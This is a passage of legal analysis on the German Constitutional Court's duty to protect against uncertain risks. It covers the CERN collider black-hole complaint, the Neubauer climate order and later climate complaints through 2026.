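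- the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment
- the *Land*'s new Cybersecurity Act
- a reporting standard that the federation and the *Länder* had agreed in 2017

They should also have gone to the administrative courts first. Those courts could have clarified whether the existing rules, properly interpreted, already required the police to weigh the risks.

The Cybersecurity Act came into force in February 2021, well after the deadline for the complaint. The complainants filed a further brief the next month, but the Court found it insufficient. They therefore had to keep up with new legislation while their case was pending and show that each new law might be inadequate. The judges were unsure whether some of the rules covered zero-day flaws. It seems harsh to make complainants bear the consequences of that doubt, although there is a case for letting the administrative courts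 interpret new laws before the Constitutional Court declares that protection is missing.

In April 2023 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2023) likewise rejected another complaint about IT security because it did not discuss the existing protective rules. In June 2025 the Court held federal powers to use surveillance software in criminal investigations partly unconstitutional (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Teilweise Verfassungswidrigkeit der strafprozessualen Ermächtigungen zur Quellen-Telekommunikationsüberwachung und zur Online-Durchsuchung*, 2025), but that case was about interference by the state itself. It is thus easier to challenge this kind of spyware for intruding on the people it targets than for making everyone else's IT less secure.

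### Why uncertainty permits more than it compels

In 2010 the Court let parliament restrict genetically modified crops without proof of harm, but in 2002 a citizen could not obtain lower radiation limits without such proof. These rulings are consistent if the Court was deciding who may act on an uncertain forecast. The judges ask whether parliament's assessment is defensible when it restricts a technology, but when a citizen demands a restriction, they ask whether the lack of one is manifestly indefensible. Uncertainty therefore makes it easier for parliament to win in both kinds of case.

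A simplified model, which no German court uses, makes the point clearer. Let *L* and *U* be the lowest and highest probabilities of harm that a competent expert could defend, *D* the size of the harm, and *C* the harm a rule must be expected to prevent to be worth its burden. If the rule would prevent the harm entirely, then:

Parliament may act if U × D > C

Parliament must act only if L × D > C

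Suppose a technology might make 10,000 people ill, and experts defend yearly probabilities between zero and 1%. The expected harm is then anything from 0 to 100 illnesses a year. If the rule is worth its burden once it prevents 20, parliament may adopt it by relying on the high estimate, but nobody can compel it to, because the low estimate is also defensible. If research narrows the range to between 0.5% and 1%, the expected harm is at least 50 illnesses and the argument for a duty becomes strong. If the range narrows to between zero and 0.1%, the expected harm is at most 10 and the restriction is hard to justify. More knowledge therefore reduces parliament's freedom, whichever way the evidence points. (In practice the Court would probably want more than a narrow excess over *C* before it found a breach.)

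European law has a similar rule. According to an opinion by the law firm GGSC (2026), published by Germany's organic food association, the case law of the European Court of Justice allows authorities to take protective measures before anyone has fully established that a risk exists or how serious it is. They must still identify the possible harm and assess it comprehensively, using the most reliable scientific data. On this account, too, the principle mainly permits authorities to act.

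There are good reasons to leave the decision to parliament. It can revise its decision as the evidence changes, and voters can remove a majority that is too timid or too reckless. But this arrangement favours the technology, which can usually go ahead while parliament does nothing. The Hessian court had tried to solve this problem by treating a technology as prohibited until parliament allowed it. That went too far, but without a rule of this kind, the people exposed to a risk often have to wait for evidence that may come only from the harm itself.

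The model also has a troubling implication for extreme risks, because if the lowest defensible probability is zero, parliament never has to act, however great the harm would be. Kalkar does not fully answer this. The Court held there that even a remote probability of a nuclear accident triggers the duty to protect, but engineers could describe how such an accident would happen. The special duty of care might fill the gap where a mistake would be irreversible. An operator can switch off a mast if later research shows it is harmful, but nobody may be able to recall a plant that has spread into the wild. The 2010 judgment gives reasons for treating the two differently, but the Court did not have to decide whether irreversibility can *compel* a legislature to act on a suspicion.

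## Why did the complaint against the CERN collider fail?

On 18 February 2010 a chamber of the Constitutional Court refused to hear a complaint that a particle collider near Geneva might create black holes and destroy the Earth (2 BvR 2502/08). Very few physicists believed this could happen. The chamber held that a catastrophe of this kind must be practically excluded according to the state of science and technology. The complaint still failed, because the woman who brought it had not explained coherently how the catastrophe could happen.

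### The complaint

CERN, the European Organisation for Nuclear Research, had twenty member states at the time, including Germany. Its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre tunnel and collides them so that physicists can look for new particles. CERN first ran the machine at about 2 trillion electronvolts (TeV) and planned to raise the energy to 14 TeV.

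The complainant was a German citizen living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN. She feared that the collisions would produce tiny black holes that would grow by swallowing the matter around them. In the worst case, she argued, the planet had less than five years left. CERN has immunity from the courts of its member states, and she directed her claim at Germany. She wanted Germany to press for limiting the collider's energy to a level older accelerators had already used, at least until somebody had empirically refuted the warning. Each member state has one vote in CERN's council, but Germany paid about 20% of the budget, which Lübbert (2008), in *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN*, a paper for the Bundestag's research service, says gave it considerable influence there.

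The administrative courts in Cologne and Münster refused an interim order. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) did not require the complainant to finish the main proceedings before filing a constitutional complaint, because the collider would reach the energy she feared before those proceedings ended, and a later judgment could not help her if she was right.

### The physicists' case for safety

Under Einstein's theory of gravity alone, the LHC cannot make black holes, because gravity between single particles is far too weak. But some theories give space extra dimensions, and in a few of them gravity becomes strong enough at the LHC's energies. Many physicists therefore hoped to see tiny black holes. They expected the black holes to evaporate almost at once by losing energy through Hawking radiation, a process Stephen Hawking had predicted. Nobody had observed this process directly, so CERN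 also needed an argument that would hold if Hawking was wrong.

It found one in cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the atmosphere, some with far more energy than the LHC can produce. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, the safety report that CERN commissioned, estimated how many sufficiently energetic ones have hit the Earth. The estimate multiplies the number that arrive per square centimetre per second by the Earth's surface in square centimetres and its age in seconds:

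(5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

About 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in the collider's two main detectors over their lifetime. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already caused more than 100,000 times as many comparable collisions.

The comparison is incomplete because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made by two beams meeting head-on could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that most such black holes would carry an electric charge, which would stop them inside the Earth whatever their speed. For neutral ones, they relied on *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, would stop even neutral black holes.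 If neutral black holes grew fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers can still see these stars.

According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article on the collider lawsuits, this argument also needed care because the strong magnetic fields of neutron stars can slow incoming cosmic rays so much that the collisions fall below the LHC's energy. The argument therefore relied heavily on white dwarfs that are dense enough and lack strong magnetic fields. Giddings and Mangano nevertheless found no basis for concern.

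Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, is more suspicious. He notes that in 1999 physicists ruled out black holes in any collider for the foreseeable future, but in 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make them. In 2003 CERN relied on the argument that such black holes would evaporate through Hawking radiation. A leading theorist questioned this a year later, and the argument from dense stars followed in 2008. Johnson thinks this pattern could be a sign of research aimed at a fixed result, but it is also what one would expect of people who take objections seriously. He also overstates the change when he writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation, because the 2008 report still uses that argument and adds the one from dense stars. The collider would be dangerous only if a black hole could be stable, neutral and fast-growing and still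 leave white dwarfs unharmed. That seems to me a strong case for safety, though not a proof.

### The standard for catastrophic harm

The chamber began with the usual three grounds for finding a breach of the duty to protect, and repeated from the phone mast order that courts need not help unproven theories to prevail. It added that all public bodies bear a heightened responsibility when they make decisions based on uncertain forecasts, especially in areas that neither science nor practice has explored. They must gather the broadest possible information to assess the risk as rationally as possible. Nine months later, the Court referred to a particular duty of care in its genetic engineering judgment.

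The chamber also restated Kalkar's sliding scale. Where many people could suffer serious harm, it is enough in principle, to trigger the state's duty to protect, that someone has recognised in advance a tendency for the harm to occur. An event of "apocalyptic" proportions must be practically excluded as a possible consequence of a scientific project, according to the state of science and technology.

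The next passage, the most demanding in the order, concerns catastrophic or apocalyptic harm that is comprehensibly possible and that scientists discuss or at least cannot fully rule out. The state must take suitable precautions against such harm and must not itself take part in creating the risk. This second obligation is unusual because in most duty-to-protect cases the state may choose among many measures, while here it would have only one.

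A risk is residual if the warning about it points only to hypothetical causal chains and raises no reasonable doubt of this kind. The state may accept such risks when it promotes research. The chamber reasoned that large experiments in basic physics would otherwise hardly be possible, since nobody can completely rule out surprises at the edge of knowledge. The authorities must still consult all available sources of knowledge and have experts assess the risk. Once they have done so responsibly, the courts largely defer to them, as in Kalkar.

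### What makes a warning credible

A complainant must first show that there is a danger. Otherwise, the chamber reasoned, officials could not distinguish the warnings they have to investigate from "irrelevant hypothetical prophecies". Isolated warnings do not oblige the state to investigate more deeply, let alone to refute them. Nor can a complainant substantiate a warning by challenging the state to disprove it, as this complaint mainly did.

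The chamber explained that someone who doubts a scientific result must address counterexamples and attempted refutations, and in an advanced field like physics must argue at a sufficient technical level. General distrust of the laws of physics is not enough. The argument also may not depend on supporting assumptions that contradict the field's established knowledge. The complainant had relied on several, including an "atto-quasar" and "superfluidity", which by her own account nobody had published or even worked out in outline.

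The causal chain must also be open to independent testing. The complainant had argued, in effect, that the disasters she considered possible showed the experiment to be dangerous, which is circular. If courts accepted this reasoning, anyone could stop any research project with a warning made to fit it. Lübbert makes the same point from the physicist's side, arguing that one can always construct a theory in which some exotic particle exists and is dangerous, especially at energies no experiment has reached.

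Finally, the size of the harm does not make up for a missing explanation of how it would happen. This is compatible with the sliding scale, under which greater harm lowers the required probability, because the scale needs a probability based on such an explanation. With about seven billion people on Earth in 2010, even a one-in-a-billion chance of its destruction would mean an expected loss of seven lives. But if nobody can say how the destruction would happen, the figure of one in a billion is made up, and a complainant could just as easily have chosen one in a thousand.

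The judges could not and did not decide the physics. They found that even the minority who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many imponderable assumptions. Most physicists who had studied the question ruled out those assumptions and considered the scenarios refuted. A news report, *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), quotes the Court as citing "overwhelming scientific opinion". The order's German word, *überwiegend*, is weaker and means only that the opinion predominates. The complaint failed because dissenters who argue only that nobody has refuted them give a court no reason to object to the government's assessment, and not simply because the minority was tiny.

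### Why nuclear power was different

The complainant could cite Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich, in which the Court had accepted that a remote chance of disaster triggers the duty to protect. The chamber distinguished those cases because nobody disputed, in fact or in theory, that a reactor contains deadly radioactivity. They concerned whether engineers could control it well enough, whereas in the CERN case the government denied that the collider created any hazard to control.

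This distinction explains the earlier rulings. A judge who knows that a reactor core could kill thousands of people can ask which barriers contain it and how they might fail, but has no comparable question to ask about a black hole that may be physically impossible. The distinction also explains why the size of the harm counted for so much in the 1978 Kalkar ruling and so little in the 2010 collider ruling.

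But the line between the existence of a hazard and its control is less clear than the chamber suggests. Johnson gives the example of a microbiology laboratory that might accidentally release an exotic pathogen. If experts agree that the microbe is deadly and contagious, the case resembles that of a nuclear reactor. If they agree only that the planned experiment *might* make it contagious, the hazard doesn't exist yet, although its mechanism is well understood. I think such a case belongs with nuclear power, because a complainant could base her account entirely on accepted biology. The order allows this, since it requires at least a hypothetically conceivable connection between the experiment and the harm, but not that the hazard already exist.

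### Could "cannot fully exclude" mean what it says?

Read literally, the two halves of the order conflict with each other. The state must take precautions against a catastrophe that experts cannot fully exclude, yet a complainant loses if she shows only that nobody has refuted her warning. But if nobody has refuted her warning, it seems that nobody has fully excluded the catastrophe.

The literal reading can't be right, because no empirical argument excludes anything fully, as the same paragraph of the order concedes with a reference to Kalkar. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, shows how the problem arises even when a safety argument looks perfect. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

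P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term may be minute. Johnson reports that Mangano put the chance of a particular white dwarf surviving, if dangerous black holes were possible, below 10⁻⁴⁰. The second term is the chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does. Ord and his co-authors thought it very bold to suppose that fewer than one in 1,000 such arguments is flawed. Even if only one in 10,000 were, they calculated that the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% for the experiment to be worth the risk. That puts the ceiling on the second term at about 1.5 in 10 million. If one argument in 1,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.015% to stay under the same ceiling.

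The possibility of an undiscovered mistake is a good reason to recheck a safety argument and to want several arguments that do not share the same weak points. It helps a complainant much less, because it exists for every experiment and every bridge. If it were enough to trigger the duty to protect, the state would have to refrain from almost everything.

Scientists would also benefit from hiding their doubts under a literal test. Johnson quotes a 2007 magazine report that CERN told its officials to describe the probability of disaster as zero rather than very small. If the constitutional duty depended on whether experts would say that disaster was "fully excluded", an organisation could avoid the duty by choosing its words, while a more candid one would have to stop work.

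The order makes better sense if one gives weight to two qualifications. The possibility must be "comprehensible", and the passage opens with doubts that arise within scientific premises currently regarded as secure. On this reading, the state must act when the uncertainty lies within accepted science, for example when virologists agree that a modified virus might spread between people but cannot say how likely this is. Doubts about accepted science itself, such as whether the laws of physics are wrong, fall into residual risk. This reading also fits how the Wyhl judgment treated gaps in knowledge.

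Under the order, a possibility that scientists "discuss" is sufficient, and physicists did discuss this one. According to Johnson, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued in a paper that nobody could rule out the black-hole scenario, and Giddings and Mangano answered only some of his points. If any exchange of this kind were enough, Germany, as a member and funder of CERN, might have been obliged to withdraw its support. The chamber avoided this result by treating the warning as incoherent, and it left open whether the duty applies at all when the danger comes from an international organisation. It did not explain how many scientists must take a possibility seriously, or how seriously, before discussion amounts to reasonable doubt.

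It is also awkward to treat a premise as secure when the experiment is meant to test it. Johnson notes that the LHC itself could have confirmed Hawking radiation or revealed extra dimensions. A safety argument that assumed the answer to either question would be weaker than one based on stars that astronomers have already observed. A court could ask which kind of argument the government relied on without judging the physics.

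### Who should check the experts

The complainant objected that the government had adopted the majority's view without examining it. The chamber held that this did not violate constitutional law. The government may rely on knowledge that counts as scientifically proven. It must consider all defensible findings, but it need not follow every opinion.

That is reasonable, but the order does not discuss where the experts came from. CERN's 2003 safety study had six authors, five of them from outside CERN. The 2008 report had five, and its title page lists four of them in CERN's theory division. (Johnson places all five there, but one worked at an institute in Moscow.) Lübbert saw no reason to doubt their honesty or competence. He also thought it almost impossible to find a qualified physicist with no ties to CERN, since so much of the field depends on its machines. Swiss and French law required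 environmental assessments, but these covered ordinary matters such as noise and waste water. Lübbert suggested that an outside review could be coordinated by parliament's office for technology assessment, which had experience in commissioning experts and dealing with conflicts of interest.

Johnson thinks judges should look at such matters themselves, asking whether the assessors have a career interest in the outcome and how many judgement calls the safety argument involves, because a long and complex argument leaves more room for bias. He also suggests comparing what scientists say in defence of an experiment with what they say elsewhere. Such questions cannot show that an experiment is dangerous, and a court that gave them too much weight could reject good science because of who had done it. But they would give more substance to the state's duty to exhaust its sources of knowledge. German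 courts already review nuclear permits in a similar way.

In October 2012 the higher administrative court in Münster rejected another appeal by a German woman against the collider. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes the explanation for the ruling, which was that, given CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008, the state of science ruled out a hazard. The physics supports that conclusion, but CERN had commissioned both reports.

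### How much authority the order carries

It would be odd to read the order as the source of a new and much stricter duty, even though its language on catastrophic harm is stronger than anything in Kalkar. Three judges issued it, and they refused to accept the complaint for decision. One reason they gave was that the complaint raised no question of fundamental importance, because Kalkar and Mülheim-Kärlich had already settled the constitutional standards they were applying.

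The key sentence, on possibilities that scientists discuss or cannot fully exclude, cites no earlier decision, though the passages around it cite several. The sentence also did not affect the result. The chamber found the complaint inadmissible, so it did not have to decide what duty Germany would have had if the warning had been coherent. The requirements for a credible warning carry more weight, because the outcome depended on them and they build on the Senate's 1987 ruling on chemical weapons.

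A later complainant can still cite the strict passage as evidence of how three constitutional judges understood the duty. The part about practically excluding an apocalyptic event rests directly on Kalkar, but she would need a senate to adopt the wider claim that the state must act whenever experts cannot fully exclude a catastrophe.

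## What did Neubauer change in 2021?

The complaint about the CERN collider failed because the complainant could not connect her warning to accepted physics. Complainants in climate cases do not have this problem, since the German government relies on the same science they do. On 24 March 2021 the Constitutional Court nevertheless rejected the claim that parliament had breached its duty to protect people from global warming. But it held the Climate Change Act partly unconstitutional because the Act postponed too much of the necessary cut in emissions, and too many of the restrictions on freedom that the cut will require, until after 2030.

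### The Act and the complainants

The Federal Climate Change Act of December 2019 required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030, and an annex set yearly emission amounts for each sector of the economy. The Act was based on the Paris Agreement, whose parties undertook to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C, and on Germany's commitment to pursue greenhouse gas neutrality by 2050. The Act set no yearly amounts after 2030, leaving the government to set them by ordinance in 2025.

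The case is named after the climate activist Luisa Neubauer, one of the complainants. The others included children, people who live on German islands or near the coast, two environmental associations, and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal. They argued that the targets were too weak and that a slow start would lead to an "emergency stop".

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) (BVerfGE 157, 30) was unanimous. The judges dismissed the associations' complaint because the Basic Law gives nobody standing as an "advocate of nature", but they admitted the individuals' main claims. A complainant did not have to suffer more than everyone else. She also did not have to wait for the harm to occur, because warming is largely irreversible and a later ruling might not help her.

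### Freedom after 2030

The successful claim relied on a carbon budget, the amount of CO2 the world can still emit before warming passes a given limit. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put this budget at 420 gigatonnes from 2018 for a 67% chance of staying within 1.5°C, and at 1,170 gigatonnes for 2°C. The German Advisory Council on the Environment chose a limit of 1.75°C and gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1% of the world's population, or 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020. The Act allowed about 7 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030. CO2 makes up about 88% of German emissions, so roughly 6.2 gigatonnes of this would be CO2. That would leave about half a gigatonne, barely enough for one year at the level of emissions expected for 2031.

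The constitution does not allow emissions to continue indefinitely, so people living in Germany after 2030 could face drastic limits on almost everything that still releases CO2. The Court reasoned that the Act already helped to determine those limits by allowing so much CO2 to be emitted beforehand. It called this an "advance interference-like effect" on freedom and tested it for proportionality, as it would an interference with a defensive right. One generation may not use up most of the CO2 budget with little effort and leave the next with a drastic burden. The judges could not tell whether the later restrictions would be unreasonable, but they cited Kalkar for the principle that the law may have to keep the risk of serious rights violations to a minimum. They gave parliament until the end of 2022 to regulate how the targets would continue after 2030, early enough for people and companies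 to develop alternatives, but did not order a stricter target for 2030.

### What the duty to protect requires

The Court confirmed that Article 2(2) obliges the state to protect life and health from the risks of climate change, such as heat waves and floods. Following Kalkar, it held that the duty begins before anyone has suffered harm. It added that the duty can extend to future generations, especially where a process is irreversible. Hasso Hofmann had made a similar argument about nuclear waste. But the duty towards future generations is purely objective. People not yet born hold no fundamental rights, so nobody can bring a complaint on their behalf. Even the youngest complainants had to rely on harm within their own lifetimes.

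The Court kept its usual three grounds for finding a breach but explained how some of them apply to climate change. A strategy that reduced emissions without aiming for climate neutrality would be manifestly unsuitable, because CO2 accumulates in the atmosphere and warming stops only when net emissions reach zero. Letting warming continue unchecked and relying on adaptation alone, such as flood protection and fresh-air corridors in cities, would be completely inadequate.

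These statements set a much more definite minimum than anything in the cases on aircraft noise or chemical weapons. The Court could be so definite because it could rely on a physical threshold, while no comparable threshold separates adequate from inadequate protection against aircraft noise.

### Why the Court found no breach

The Act aimed for climate neutrality and capped yearly emissions, so the complainants needed to show that it fell significantly short of the protection goal. They argued that the Paris target was itself too weak, because warming above 1.5°C makes it more likely that the climate will pass tipping points. The IPCC thought that warming of between about 1.5°C and 2°C could trigger the irreversible loss of the Greenland ice sheet. The judges replied that how much warming to allow is a value judgement that cannot be derived from a scientific report, and that the uncertainties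 in the IPCC's findings left parliament considerable discretion. They added that a limit of 1.5°C might be advisable to protect the climate, but that the Paris target might still sufficiently protect the health of people in Germany.

The complainants also argued that a 55% cut was not enough even for the Paris target. The Court largely accepted this. The figure dated from 2010, when the government was presumably trying only to keep warming below 2°C. But the judges did not find it evident that adaptation would fail to reduce the health effects of 2°C of warming in Germany to a constitutionally acceptable level. Finally, the complainants cited studies predicting that existing measures would cut emissions by only 51% or 52%. The Court answered that there was still time to close the gap by 2030.

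The reasoning about adaptation is the least convincing part of the order. The Court never specified how much protection of health Article 2(2) requires, so it had no standard for measuring a shortfall. It also expected the complainants to show that adaptation would fail, which is very hard when nobody knows what measures will exist in 2060. In its defence, the Court limited its finding to the present and required Parliament to keep the goal of climate neutrality and continue reducing permitted emissions.

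The complainants also claimed a right to an "ecological minimum standard of living". The judges did not decide whether this right exists, but cited the CERN order of 2010 for the view that other fundamental rights already require protection against environmental damage "of catastrophic or even apocalyptic proportions". The senate thus repeated the language of the chamber that issued the CERN order, but did not adopt the chamber's wider statement that the state must take precautions against any catastrophe experts cannot fully exclude.

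The Court also applied the duty to protect much less strictly in Neubauer than in its CERN order, which required that a catastrophe be practically excluded. In Neubauer, it was enough that Germany had ratified the Paris Agreement and passed a climate law, and that preventing catastrophic conditions seemed possible with the necessary efforts. This must be partly because Germany could decline to support an experiment but cannot stop global warming by itself. Still, the comparison suggests that the strict standard is much easier to apply to a danger that does not yet exist than to one already under way.

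### Article 20a and the special duty of care

Legislators deliberately created no individual right to environmental protection when they reformed the constitution in 1994, so a complainant cannot rely on Article 20a alone to make the state protect the natural foundations of life. But the article binds parliament, and any interference with a fundamental right must be compatible with it. The judges therefore examined Article 20a as part of the claim about freedom.

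In its 2010 judgment on genetic engineering, the Court referred to a particular duty of care without explaining what would breach it. In 2021 it held more specifically that when science is uncertain about cause and effect in the environment, parliament must take into account even mere indications that serious or irreversible harm is possible, if they are sufficiently reliable.

The IPCC's estimates qualified because the panel evaluates the research extensively, checks the quality of its conclusions and states the remaining uncertainty. Uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could alone change the global budget by 400 gigatonnes in either direction, nearly as much as the entire budget for 1.5°C. Germany's 1.1% share would then shift by about 4.4 gigatonnes. The government considered the estimates too uncertain to support any conclusions, but the Court pointed out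 that the true budget could equally be smaller than the estimate.

The Court nevertheless found that parliament had fulfilled its duty of care. The Act would use up most, but not all, of the 6.7 gigatonnes by 2030, and the figure was too uncertain to serve as an exact limit. Parliament therefore need not follow a reliable warning exactly, but it must consider the warning and may not wait for full proof. The Court also held that Article 20a created no separate duty in this case to investigate the facts or give reasons, so it is less clear how anyone could show that parliament had ignored a warning.

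Article 20a protects the natural foundations of life, which limits its use against other technologies. A modified plant that spreads in the wild clearly affects those foundations, but a failure of hospital software could kill many patients without damaging nature. Their relatives would have to rely on Article 2(2), for which the Court has not laid down the same rule about reliable indications.

They could argue that it should apply there too, since life ranks at least as high as the environment and death is irreversible. Kalkar and the CERN order had already required special care under uncertainty without relying on Article 20a. The argument seems good, but a court would have to go further than Neubauer to accept it.

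A complainant challenging a new technology might also have no statutory target to rely on. The Court used the Paris temperature limit as a constitutional standard because parliament had written it into the Climate Change Act and so specified what Article 20a requires. If parliament has set no goal for a technology, judges have to find one themselves, which they are usually reluctant to do.

### How much did the order tighten?

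The public-law scholar Gregor Kirchhof considers the protection of freedom over time a new legal institution and thinks the decision looks beyond environmental law. Kotulla and Kotulla (2022), in *Bundesverfassungsgericht und Klimaschutz*, report doubts about whether the Court should take over framework decisions that belong to the elected legislature, an objection that recalls the 1975 dissent. Jahn (2022) sees a more restrained Court, which gives its own review a subordinate role and essentially enforces the international obligations Germany has accepted, together with their consequences for freedom.

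Jahn's reading fits the outcome well. The Court measured parliament against a target that parliament itself had chosen, and it ordered a timetable that ran further into the future rather than deeper cuts. Despite this restraint, the Court also limited parliament's freedom to weaken its climate goal. Parliament must make any change to the fundamental goal recognisable and adopt it in a public legislative process. It must also justify a weaker goal, unless new research shows that warming is less harmful than scientists now fear.

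It is harder to argue that the Court made the duty to protect much stricter. It added a requirement of climate neutrality and a reference to future generations, but the test stayed the same and the claim failed. The tightening came mainly through freedom rights. Oddly, a young woman can challenge a climate law on the ground that later climate policy may stop her from driving, but has so far had no success in arguing that heat may kill her. The doctrinal reason is that the state itself would impose the driving ban, but that will not satisfy someone whose main concern is the warming.

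The Court also drew opposite conclusions from uncertainty about the size of the budget. Under Article 20a, the uncertainty was a reason to accept parliament's choice, but in the claim about freedom it was a reason to demand precautions. This difference follows from the stricter review that applies to defensive rights. A complainant therefore gains a lot if she can present a failure to protect her as a future restriction by the state.

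That will not be possible for most technologies. The argument applies only where people are permanently using up a limited stock and a legal duty will eventually force them to stop. Overuse of a groundwater reserve might qualify. A dangerous laboratory probably would not, because a year of operation without an accident uses up nothing that later generations need.

The order also requires parliament to set emission amounts itself, or at least to lay down detailed criteria for them. The Bundestag's approval of a government ordinance is not enough. The Court refused to extend Kalkar's argument for open terms and dynamic protection to emission amounts, reasoning that a climate law has to set new developments in motion, not merely keep up with them. This gives the Kalkar farmer, who had wanted parliament to fix the permissible risk, some support, but only in climate law.

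### After the order

Parliament amended the Climate Protection Act within months, and the changes came into force on 31 August 2021. It raised the 2030 emissions reduction target from 55% to 65%, although the Court had not required this, and set targets of 88% for 2040 and climate neutrality for 2045. It also set yearly reduction targets for 2031 to 2040.

In January 2022, a chamber of the Court limited the new argument about freedom when it refused to hear eleven complaints, mostly by minors and young adults, that demanded stricter climate laws from the *Länder*. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding the regulation of greenhouse gas reduction pathways* (2022) explains the decision. An advance effect on freedom exists only if a legislature is bound by at least a roughly recognisable emissions budget, and no *Land* has one. Complainants must also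 generally challenge the whole framework of permitted emissions, because a single act or omission will rarely impose a disproportionate burden on later generations. Given the existing federal law, the chamber also found no breach of the duty to protect. Verfassungsblog's *Keine Restmenge, keine Vorwirkung* (2022) notes that the *Länder* still have some responsibility for the climate.

In May 2022 the Court also refused, without giving reasons, to hear a complaint by young people against the improved Act. The complainants then took their case to the European Court of Human Rights.

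### KlimaSeniorinnen

While that case was pending, the Strasbourg court decided a similar one, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, on 9 April 2024. It held for the first time that a state had violated the Convention by doing too little to limit climate change. It read Article 8, which protects private and family life, as including a right to effective state protection from serious effects of climate change on life, health and quality of life. An association of elderly women won the case. The court declared two other climate cases inadmissible the same day, according to Jean-Monnet-Saar's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*.

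The judgment helps individuals much less than associations. An individual must show that climate change affects her with high intensity and that she has a pressing need for personal protection. In *Engels and Others v. Germany* (2025), three judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the young Germans' application because the applicants had described the dangers of heat, floods and air pollution only in general terms. None of them had a critical illness that climate change might worsen and that adaptation could not relieve. In 2021, by contrast, the Constitutional Court had not required complainants to suffer more than other people.

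The Constitutional Court denied associations standing in 2021, but that could change. The environmental organisation Deutsche Umwelthilfe has since cited KlimaSeniorinnen in a new German complaint to argue that it may sue. The European Convention on Human Rights ranks only as an ordinary federal statute in German law, but the Constitutional Court uses it as a guide when interpreting the Basic Law. If the court followed the European Court of Human Rights on standing, an organisation could bring a case without first finding a suitable individual, though a complainant would still have to prove a breach.

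### The complaints of 2024 and 2026

The new complaints concern an amendment of July 2024. Parliament kept the national targets but abolished the binding targets for individual sectors, along with each ministry's responsibility for meeting its own. The government must now adopt further measures only if two consecutive annual assessments show that emissions are on course to exceed the total allowed for the decade.

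In a brief for one group of complainants, Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2026) cite figures from the Expert Council on Climate Issues, which reviews Germany's emissions data and projections. In May 2026 the council expected emissions for 2021 to 2030 to exceed the permitted total by 60 to 100 million tonnes. The government does not have to act unless the council finds another overshoot in 2027. Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), who represent other complainants, add that the council also found an overshoot in 2024 but not in 2025, so the government did not have to act even though the council found overshoots in two of three years.

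The complaint does not look especially strong for this decade, because the expected overshoot is only about 1 to 1.6% of the permitted total. For the 2030s, the council projects a far more serious excess of 584 million tonnes, or 21%, but the government is not obliged to adopt measures for that decade until 2030. This delay resembles the postponement the Court objected to in 2021. However, parliament has now set targets up to 2045, and the Court held in 2021 that the prospect of missing an interim target is not in itself unconstitutional. The outcome may depend largely on whether parliament needs a special justification when it keeps a target but weakens the means of reaching it.

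The complaint on which Günther filed their brief was still pending in July 2026. That month the Court ruled on an earlier heating law, but according to ntv's *Verfassungsklage wegen Beratungszeit für Heizungsgesetz gescheitert* (2026), that case was about how much time members of parliament were given to debate the law.

Also in July 2026, the Bundestag passed a heating law that dropped the requirement for new heating systems to use 65% renewable energy and the ban on running fossil-fuel boilers from 2045. Parliament's research service had left open how the Court would judge constitutional doubts about the bill (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026). Deutsche Umwelthilfe and four young tenants lodged a complaint in September, objecting that the law allows fossil heating for decades to come (Kirchner, 2026, *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*).

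On 30 November 2026 the environmental association BUND and several individuals, including three schoolchildren from Leipzig, announced another constitutional complaint. They are challenging the heating law, subsidies for new gas power plants and a law that lets most industries capture their CO2 and store it underground, according to *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz* (Jendrischik, 2026). Their lawyer, Franziska Heß, wants to show that retreating from the fossil fuel phase-out affects each individual's freedom.

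The chamber order of January 2022 is a serious obstacle to the complaints, because they challenge three laws rather than the whole framework of permitted emissions. The challenge to the heating law seems the most promising, because in 2021 the Court required parliament to make clear in good time which products would have to change, and the ban on fossil-fuel boilers from 2045 had done that.

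## Does the duty cover dangers that arise abroad?

The Constitutional Court has held that the duty to protect also covers dangers that arise abroad. When such a danger threatens people in Germany, the state must do what it can at home and seek a solution with other states. This applies to climate change, even though most greenhouse gas comes from other countries and the climate would go on warming if Germany stopped all its emissions tomorrow. People abroad can rely on the duty only under strict conditions, which the Court set out in July 2025 in a case about American drones.

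### Problems no state can solve alone

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the objection that no German law could protect the Neubauer complainants because Germany causes just under 2% of the world's yearly emissions. According to its *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), Article 20a obliges the state to work for climate protection internationally, and the state cannot excuse itself by pointing to emissions elsewhere. The Court reasoned similarly about the right to life. A state that cannot avert a danger alone must seek a solution through negotiations, treaties or international organisations, and take its own measures as part of that effort. The duty based on the right to life matters for other technologies because Article 20a covers only the natural foundations of life.

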